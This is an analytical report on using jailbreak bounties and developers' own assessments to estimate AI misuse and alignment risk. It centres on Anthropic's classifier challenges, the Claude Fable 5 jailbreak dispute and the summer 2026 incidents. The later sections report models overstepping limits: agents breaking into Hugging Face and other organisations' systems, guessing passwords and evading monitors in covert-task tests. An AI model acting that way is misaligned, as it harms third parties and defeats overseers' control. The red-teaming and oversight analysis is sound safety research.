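Small failure rates matter a lot when attackers can try many times. The system card also reports a test in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, compared with 96.23% for an earlier model. If the attempts were independent, Astra would have an 81% chance of withstanding 100 in a row, and the earlier model would have a 2% chance. Astra's chance would drop to 12% over 1,000 attempts.

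### Anthropic's 2024 bounty and 2025 public challenge

Anthropic has published enough about two of its contests to apply these methods. Both tested Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check users' prompts and the model's answers. The company invited experienced jailbreakers to attack a prototype in 2024, then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025.

| | 2024 bounty | February 2025 public challenge |
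|---|---|---|
| Questions to pass | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours and over 300,000 chats |
| Prizes offered | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | $10,000 for passing all questions, $20,000 for a universal jailbreak |
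| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The winners of the public challenge shared $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists four winning teams. One passed all eight questions with a universal jailbreak, another did so with a borderline-universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

The result of the public challenge is consistent with the earlier null result. After 3,000 hours without a find, the Jeffreys formula gives a 33% chance of at least one in the next 3,700 hours, so a find was not very surprising even if the system had not changed.

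But the system had probably changed a great deal. The 2024 prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic developed a more practical version. In a test on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Its refusal rate on ordinary users' requests was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's. The public challenge apparently used something close to this newer version, and the prototype's null result is poor evidence about a system that refuses so much less.

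The contest rules also differed, and eight questions on one subject may be easier to pass than ten on several. Anthropic acknowledges that the public challenge was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. And Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

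Even with such good records, the discovery rate in the public challenge depends on what one counts:

- One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours gives a rate of one per 3,700 hours.
- Including the borderline case gives one per 1,850 hours.
- Counting all four winners gives one per 925 hours.
- Counting one universal jailbreak, but including the time of everyone who tried, gives one per 10,000 hours or more.

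A rate estimated from a single find is also very uncertain. The 95% interval around one find in 3,700 hours runs from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

### Bounties since 2025

In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had just offered up to $25,000 for breaking safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then moved the participants on to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). It updated its announcement after the first stage ended, but the announcement doesn't include how many hours participants spent or how many jailbreaks they found.

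That autumn, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to pass ten questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to pass them with several jailbreaks. OpenAI's next bounty of this kind, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 for passing five questions. Five questions are presumably easier to pass than ten, so an unclaimed $25,000 would be stronger evidence of resistance to jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5, other things being equal.

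The leading programmes' terms in 2026 were:

| Programme | Top reward | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | $35,000 | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that passes a biosafety test on GPT-5.6 |
| Google's AI programme | $20,000 | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of private data and theft of models, but not jailbreaks |

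Anthropic's terms come from its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), and OpenAI's come from OpenAI (2026). OpenAI doubled its reward in July. Google's terms come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI also has a public programme for other dangers, such as attackers taking control of a user's AI agent. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from that programme and leaves them to private bounties, according to its launch announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

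Higher rewards don't show that jailbreaks have become more expensive to find. Anthropic's top reward has risen from $15,000 to $35,000 since 2024, but the company sets the reward and may have raised it to attract more searchers. A rising reward would measure the cost to break only if the sponsor kept raising it until someone claimed it, and reported when that happened.

Companies publish the terms of their bounties much more often than the results. In January 2026 Anthropic said that 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer system had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Security* (2026). The 95% upper bound on the rate is one jailbreak per 567 hours, compared with one per 1,000 hours for the 2024 null result. By this measure, the newer result is weaker, though the testers may have been more skilled or the target more realistic. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages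 on their current jailbreak bounties give no results. The next section covers the bounty on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which left more of a public record.

Specialist firms do some outside testing. Gray Swan, which develops automated tools for attacking AI systems, tested a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers and later worked with OpenAI on tests of GPT-6 Astra. Interpreting these tests, like interpreting a bounty, requires knowing how much effort the testers made, how skilled they were and what counted as success.

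### Narrow scope, secrecy and low payouts

The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that developers' bounties should cover almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, including dangerous answers that a jailbreak produces only some of the time. It particularly criticizes OpenAI's rule that a flaw must be reproducible at least half the time, though OpenAI's announcement applies that rule only to hijacked agents, not to jailbreaks. A method that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries, so reliability matters little to a patient attacker.

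A narrow scope also has advantages. A fixed list of questions makes it fairly clear what counts as a find, as clear resolution criteria do for a prediction market. If a bounty paid for anything harmful, its sponsor would have to judge each report separately, and a null result would be hard to interpret. The better solution is probably to run several narrow bounties on different harms and report the results of each separately.

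Secrecy is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell a bounty that found nothing from one whose sponsor didn't disclose what it found. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its permission, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement for its GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a private bounty found a universal jailbreak, and that the developer would have an 80% chance of publishing a null result but only a 30% chance of publishing a jailbreak. If the developer publishes nothing, the chance that the bounty found one rises to 78%.

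Developers have a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, since publishing it would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the number of jailbreaks found, the hours spent or the money paid, all of which Anthropic published for its public challenge.

The evidence for the complaint about low payouts is weaker. According to the forum post, OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded only six reports, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but it also suggests that few people may have known of the programme, or that OpenAI may have interpreted its rules strictly to save money. Knowing the number of rejected reports would help distinguish between these explanations.

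Larger rewards would probably attract more skilled searchers, which would make a null result more convincing. Ozment warns that they can also be expensive, since a company has to pay for every new flaw, and that bounties may encourage people to find flaws and then resell them. The expense seems a weak objection for the largest AI developers, because even 20 rewards of $50,000 would cost only $1 million. The risk of resale is more serious, and is a reason to vet participants.

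*Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* argues that bounties have more impact than extra testing during development or governments buying flaws. But its argument is about discovering and disclosing software flaws, and a bounty can do this well while measuring risk badly. If searchers find ten jailbreaks and the developer fixes them all, the model may end up safer than one that nobody examined closely, even though its bounty turned up more jailbreaks.

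### What a bounty leaves out

Of the four links in the chain from attempt to harm, a bounty provides evidence mainly about getting past the safeguards. Even for that, the probability depends on how hard attackers try, which the bounty doesn't measure. For Model M, the Jeffreys formula gives:

| Hours that attackers spend after release | Chance that they find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
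| 1,000 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| 100,000 | 90% |

The number of hours attackers spend searching for a jailbreak depends on how many people want to cause harm, which a bounty for experts doesn't measure. Attackers may not have to search at all if someone else publishes a jailbreak.

A bounty is also little help in estimating the damage. The grader in Anthropic's public challenge compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. This checked whether the answer was detailed, not whether anyone could use it to build a weapon, escape the police and hurt people.

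Suppose there is a 70% chance that attackers find a universal jailbreak for Model M. If one jailbreak in ten leads to a billion-dollar incident, the risk from jailbreaks is 7%, but if one in a thousand does, it is 0.07%. The market's 4%, the experts' 2% and the developer's 0.2% all lie between these figures, so the null result can't show which is closest.

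## A null result tested in public: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a bounty result much like the invented one for Model M. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours attacking the model's cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. On 12 June, the US government restricted access to the model after learning of a reported jailbreak. The bounty and the report were about different things, so the report didn't show that the bounty result was wrong.

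### What Anthropic published at launch

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5 is public, and it has filters that send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

In its launch post, Anthropic reported the bounty's null result with two qualifications. It thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and it disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had "made progress towards one" in brief testing.

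The system card describes two jailbreaks that the launch post doesn't mention. According to SC Media, the bounty's participants found them in about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, and each worked on one specific task. Anthropic also had an automated attacker try mostly simple hacking tasks. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8.

### From the launch to the end of the ban

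Within days, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also pointed out that the filters are separate from the model, so they still work when someone overcomes the model's own refusals.

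On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

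Lutnick's letter didn't explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

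The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Lifting the controls doesn't show that the original risk was small. Lutnick based the decision on the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and by then Anthropic had added a filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported method over 99% of the time. Imposing the controls is also weak evidence that the risk was large. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

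### Four claims under one word

In Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed within days. Anthropic maintained throughout June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both could be right, because people were using "jailbreak" for several different claims:

| Claim | State of the evidence on 30 June | Did the bounty test it? |
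|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak: one method unlocks a wide range of forbidden help | Anthropic knew of none | Yes, and it found none |
| Partial bypass: a method gets a particular answer that the safeguards should block | Amazon's researchers had found one | Yes, and it found two |
| The answer is one that weaker models also give | True of Amazon's examples, by Anthropic's tests | No |
| The answer gives an attacker real help towards harm | No public demonstration | No |

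A forecasting question on whether anyone would jailbreak Fable 5 within a week could therefore have resolved either way, unless its resolution criteria specified which claim counted.

For the third claim, Anthropic gave Amazon's examples to other models. Many weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. If those tests are right, the uplift from these answers was close to zero, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models. The tests don't show how much the same method would help with flaws that weaker models can't find.

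### Katie Moussouris's reading of the paper

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties, believed she was the only outside expert to have read the Amazon paper. Anthropic gave her a copy. She told *The Atlantic* that the company wasn't paying her, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

Her account is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested the models on software with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. She says Fable 5 helped with ordinary defensive work, and people then had to carry out several steps by hand. She didn't consider this a bypass and thought the export controls were a mistake. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the method easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it.

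Using known and planted flaws makes sense in an experiment because the researchers can check the answers, but it makes the results less informative about danger. Weaker models can find many such flaws too, so the paper couldn't show whether the method gives access to the abilities that made Mythos 5 too risky for general release. That would require testing the method on flaws that only the strongest models can find.

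The government's reported reasoning doesn't fill this gap. According to CyberScoop, officials concluded that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That is a reasonable inference about getting past the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers would help an adversary who already has other models and tools.

Moussouris also predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the method almost completely, but it acknowledges that the new filter stops harmless coding requests more often. A full estimate of the filter's effect on risk would have to include the flaws that defenders fail to fix because of it.

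### 0DIN's count of old jailbreaks

0DIN, a company that runs a bounty for AI flaws and sells a scanner for finding them, published a different kind of evidence during the ban. It keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tries them on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives the number that worked:

| Model | Known jailbreaks that still worked |
|---|---|
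| Claude Opus 4.7 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 |

Hall calls the 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. The shorter test could also explain some of the drop from 91. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so we can't calculate what share of the jailbreaks failed.

The count measures how well a model resists old jailbreaks. A developer can block every jailbreak in a catalogue without making it harder to find a new one, which is the difficulty the bounty measured. The catalogue also consists of methods that worked on some earlier model, so a new model may do better on it just by being different.

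The count doesn't measure how dangerous the answers were either. Anthropic reports that an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 with harmful requests about hacking, and that the model complied with none. 0DIN's count of 11 may be higher because 0DIN tested other subjects or counted milder answers as successes. Hall doesn't break the 11 down by subject or severity.

0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that new models still have weaknesses, which is a reason to want the details, though Hall also credits Anthropic with a large improvement. Hall says Pliny's viral claim led to the ban, but Anthropic, which worked with the government on the evidence, says the Amazon report did.

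### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Much of the confusion in June came from having no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic responded by drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The draft from Anthropic covers only cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

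- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the method.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it.

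Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw then, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Amazon finding's score depends heavily on the first criterion, capability gain. If Anthropic is right that the method gave attackers nothing new, it is CJS-0. If the method also worked on flaws that weaker models miss, its capability gain would be above zero, and its simplicity would then raise the score considerably. The developer has an interest in a low score, so someone independent should assess the capability gain.

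The criteria correspond fairly well to the steps from attempt to harm. Capability gain is evidence about whether the model's help is enough. Ease and discoverability affect how many attackers get past the safeguards, and breadth affects how many kinds of attack they can try. But converting a level into a probability would require records of how often jailbreaks at each level led to harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that such records showed that one minor (CJS-1) jailbreak in 100,000 leads to a billion-dollar incident, compared with one critical (CJS-4) jailbreak in 100. If attackers found 20 CJS-1 jailbreaks in a model, these would add a risk of about 0.02%. A 70% chance of one CJS-4 jailbreak would add 0.7%, or 35 times as much.

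The rule that assessors can only raise a level makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since underrating a dangerous flaw is usually worse than overrating one. But the rule would bias an estimate of expected loss upwards, so a risk analyst should also ask for the assessors' best guess.

Anthropic had published its draft of the scale by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026) described it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. In late November Anthropic still called it an early draft on its page, and there is no public sign that a government or another developer has adopted it.

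### What a reader on 9 June should have inferred

The null result was good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards weren't weak. As with Model M, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak made it unlikely that people like the participants could find one more often than once in 333 hours. But the bounty gave little evidence about whether the safeguards were good or excellent, because the chance of a null result was 61% if the true rate was one jailbreak per 2,000 hours and 95% if it was one per 20,000.

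The two task-specific jailbreaks deserved at least as much attention. The Jeffreys formula used earlier for null results extends to cases with some finds, and gives these chances of at least one new jailbreak after release:

| Hours of attacks after release | Task-specific jailbreak | Universal jailbreak, ignoring AISI's progress | Universal jailbreak, counting AISI's progress as a find |
|---|---|---|---|
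| 1,000 | 82% | 29% | 65% |
| 3,700 | 98% | 54% | 90% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 70% | 97% |

The second row uses the hours that participants spent in Anthropic's week-long public challenge in 2025. The last column counts AISI's unfinished work as one complete success but adds nothing for AISI's hours, which Anthropic didn't publish, so its figures are probably too high. The figures in the previous column are probably too low. All the figures assume that attackers after release are about as skilled as the bounty's participants.

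A careful reader would therefore have expected a report of a narrow jailbreak within days or weeks, and thought a universal one quite likely in the longer run. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) described breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That description is fair for one attacker with limited time, but less reassuring when thousands of people can try.

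Like any bounty, this one revealed very little about the chance of serious harm.

The news of the following days should have changed these estimates only slightly. The chance of finding at least one narrow jailbreak in 3,700 hours is about 98% if people find one every 1,000 hours on average, and nearly 100% if they find one every 100 hours, so learning that someone had found one barely helps to distinguish between these rates. The absence of a universal jailbreak by 30 June was also weak evidence of safety, because the public had been able to attack the model for only three days.

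## How developers estimate the risks of their own models

The bounty on Claude Fable 5 covered only misuse for hacking. Anthropic also had to judge the model's other dangers, and much of the evidence for such judgements stays inside the company. A developer's own estimate can therefore rest on better evidence than any outsider has, but the developer also has a stake in the result.

### Thresholds, verbal levels and numbers

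Many of these estimates use thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI rates a model High or, above that, Critical in areas such as cybersecurity. In February 2026, it treated a newly launched model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, according to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. *Path to Astra*, from September, names GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

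Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

A threshold mainly concerns one step between an attempt and harm, whether the model's help is enough, so it doesn't give the probability of harm. It also doesn't show differences between models on the same side of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited flaws in an old version of Firefox in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic still puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for cyber risk, though it thinks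 the model is getting closer to the higher one.

Other estimates are verbal levels. Anthropic uses them for alignment risk, the risk that a model's own unauthorised actions lead to serious harm. It called this risk "very low" for Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Fable 5.1 in September.

Published probabilities are rare. Model M's developer, who gives a figure of 0.2%, is being unusually helpful.

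### How Anthropic arrived at "very low"

The full level for Opus 5 was "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. In April, Anthropic had judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for previous models. Mythos Preview was more capable and worked with more autonomy, but the company's monitoring had improved.
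2. In two tests of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Opus 5 succeeded more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview.
3. Opus 5 behaved better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most measures. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, it tried to get round filters or network restrictions, or to get into a service illegitimately. An earlier version that had lost its login to a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic saw these as attempts to finish the user's task, and didn't think they reflected significant risk.
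4. Opus 5 showed some awareness that it was in a test, which could make good behaviour misleading. Anthropic thought this unlikely to have changed the overall result, partly because it had used real company code in the tests.
5. Since Opus 5 was neither more capable overall than Fable 5 nor worse behaved, the risk was no higher than before.

None of these steps involves calculating a probability. Opus 5 gets its level by comparison with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, so any mistake in the April judgement carries over to July. Increases that might each look insignificant can also add up without anyone changing the level. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10%, the risk would end up about 2.6 times as high.

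Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 left a lot of room for judgement. In one of the hidden-task tests, the model escaped the monitor's notice 22% of the time in one setting and 13.9% in another. Mythos Preview did so 15% of the time in both settings, against the weaker monitor that Anthropic was using in April. Anthropic concluded that its case for "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" was not significantly weaker. That may be right, but Anthropic didn't specify in its argument what success rate would have changed its mind.

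### Why nobody can score a verbal level

One reader might take "very low" to mean 0.01% a year and another 1%. For a billion-dollar incident, the first would calculate an expected annual loss of $100,000 and the second $10 million. Because Anthropic didn't say which figure it meant, nobody can judge how well calibrated its estimate was, whatever happens afterwards.

Anthropic has also used the same words for different amounts of risk. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from that summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The level was still "very low" in July 2026, although Anthropic believed the risk had gone up with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again describes the risk as "very low", but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

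Even a developer can confuse its own risk ratings. When Anthropic (2026) launched Fable 5, the summary described the model's alignment risk as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June, 16 days later. Readers could see that two parts of the system card disagreed, but they couldn't have worked out from the test results which rating was right.

A developer could make a risk level testable by giving it a probability range. If "very low" meant below 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be at most about 1%, so a single catastrophe in that time would be strong evidence against the estimate. The developer would also have to specify the period and the kind of harm. Anthropic's July conclusion was about "significantly harmful outcomes", while its September conclusion was about "catastrophic harm". A break-in at a real company might count as significantly harmful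 but not catastrophic.

### What only the developer knows

Developers can test a model without its safeguards, watch how its behaviour changes during training and search the records of its use. They also know about models that nobody outside has seen. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release and that appears to be more powerful than Mythos.

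Developers know some things that could completely change an outsider's estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers one example, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. A bounty on the public version of a model doesn't test conversations that bypass that version's filters, so an outsider who relied on the bounty would have missed this route.

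Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic (2025) removed passages from its pilot report if they could help people misuse its models, or if they revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It showed the full text to an internal review team and to METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate.

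### Reasons to understate or overstate

Developers' most obvious reason to understate a risk is that releasing a model brings in revenue. A higher risk estimate can also lead to expensive safeguards, a delay or unwelcome attention from the government, which cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. If a model later causes harm, the victims' lawyers could use a written admission of danger against its developer.

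Developers also have reasons to overstate the risk. Calling a model dangerous suggests that it is powerful, which may impress customers and investors. A developer that has warned of a danger also looks better after an accident than one that dismissed it.

Precaution can have the same effect without dishonesty. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could help novices build a weapon, it may reasonably add safeguards as if the model could. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 reaches CB-1, and treats it as if it does. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. OpenAI was also explaining a precaution when it announced in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for Astra, and it could have said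 this even if it thought the model had a fairly low probability of having the ability.

Developers are sometimes more worried than outsiders. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which would be a worrying sign that AI was speeding up its own development. METR suspects that the staff overestimated the effect. Anthropic's official estimate was also much lower, with overall progress less than twice as fast.

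### Telling honest error from bias

If a developer's errors are honest, its estimates should be too high about as often as they are too low. If ten estimates turned out to be wrong, honest errors would make nine or more of them too low only about 1% of the time. Nobody can run this check on risk levels stated in words, so for now the best evidence of honesty is how developers reach their judgements.

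Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five of them initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that it fell short.

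METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and some of the five may well have misunderstood the question. But anyone who gave a reassuring answer because they misunderstood the question would never have had a chance to correct it. Following up only the worrying answers biases the result downwards even if everyone is honest.

Changes to a threshold are another warning sign. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover models that could significantly help threat actors, and now covers only those that can stand in for scarce experts. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and rejects Anthropic's explanation for the change. He also objects that Anthropic describes the change as a clarification in the system card but as a revision in its policy. A developer can have good reasons to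 redefine a threshold after learning more about the danger. To show that it isn't doing so to keep a model below the threshold, it could publish its verdicts under both the old and new definitions for the next few models.

Disclosures that embarrass a developer are evidence of honesty. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits Anthropic's August report with revealing alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. His praise depends on the assumption that Anthropic hasn't silently left out the most alarming information, which only someone with access to its internal records could check.

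### The estimates and the events of summer 2026

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, from August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test was scored.

OpenAI's earlier High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex was a judgement that the model might be very good at hacking. The attack, if anything, supports that judgement. But the rating didn't include a probability that OpenAI's own agents would leave a test and attack a real company. Someone who relied on the rating would have worried mainly about criminals among OpenAI's customers.

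#### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic started searching its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, but Anthropic later found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

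Anthropic had come close to predicting this kind of problem. In its April assessment, it wrote that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get past obstacles and was better than earlier models at working around restrictions. It also admitted to errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security, and thought the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models. Yet the Opus 5 system card, published on 24 July, a day after the search began, still put the level at "very low". It doesn't list the search among the evidence for that level.

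The breaches don't disprove a "very low" estimate of the risk, because no catastrophe happened. They also occurred under unusual conditions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfiguration let the models reach the internet.

But the breaches do weaken two parts of the argument behind the level:

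- **Monitoring.** A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that an incident from April went unnoticed for about three months, and sees no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.
- **Awareness of tests.** The letter quotes Anthropic's account of how Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it thinks it is in a test. Here, the same belief led it to do harm.

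Low rates also add up over many uses, as they do over many attacks on a safeguard. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. Anthropic estimates that Opus 5 attempts to get round restrictions in at most 0.01% of outputs, which would mean up to 10,000 attempts in 100 million outputs.

In August Anthropic raised its risk level to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the breaches, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower level. The breaches are evidence about how far to trust those arguments, though The Next Web takes the company's explanation to mean that it had no new evidence. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a developer's controls are strong, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and a 20% chance that they are weak, with a 1% risk. If breaches like these have a 10% chance under strong controls and a 60% chance under weak ones, then seeing them raises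 the chance that the controls are weak from 20% to 60%. The overall risk rises from 0.28% to 0.64%, so raising the level was reasonable even without a catastrophe.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's earlier Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, because that rating concerned the model's ability to hack, not whether it stays within its authorised scope.

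By giving up a release, OpenAI showed that it took its own test results seriously. The decision cost it money, which makes it more convincing than a warning that costs nothing. But when developers withhold models, a list of risk levels for released models leaves out some of the most worrying ones and makes a developer's technology look less dangerous than it is.

### What outside reviewers have confirmed or changed

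METR's most detailed published criticism is of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

METR's main complaint was about the staff survey, in which the lowest possible answer was "<50%". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

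METR also thought Anthropic had ruled out too little, because even AI that couldn't fully replace researchers could run all the experiments while people chose the direction, and this might speed up progress dangerously. METR based its own conclusion partly on its tests of Opus 4.6 and partly on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field in the months it had been public. This independent evidence makes METR's agreement with Anthropic more convincing.

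Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, though it made no cuts. The review didn't cover the stronger Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already described by the time METR finished in late April. As a result of the review, METR expected Anthropic to correct its claim about the survey's participants.

METR's later check on Mythos 5.1 was less independent. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. This conclusion is consistent with Anthropic's judgement, but it shouldn't count as a second estimate of equal weight, because both used much of the same evidence.

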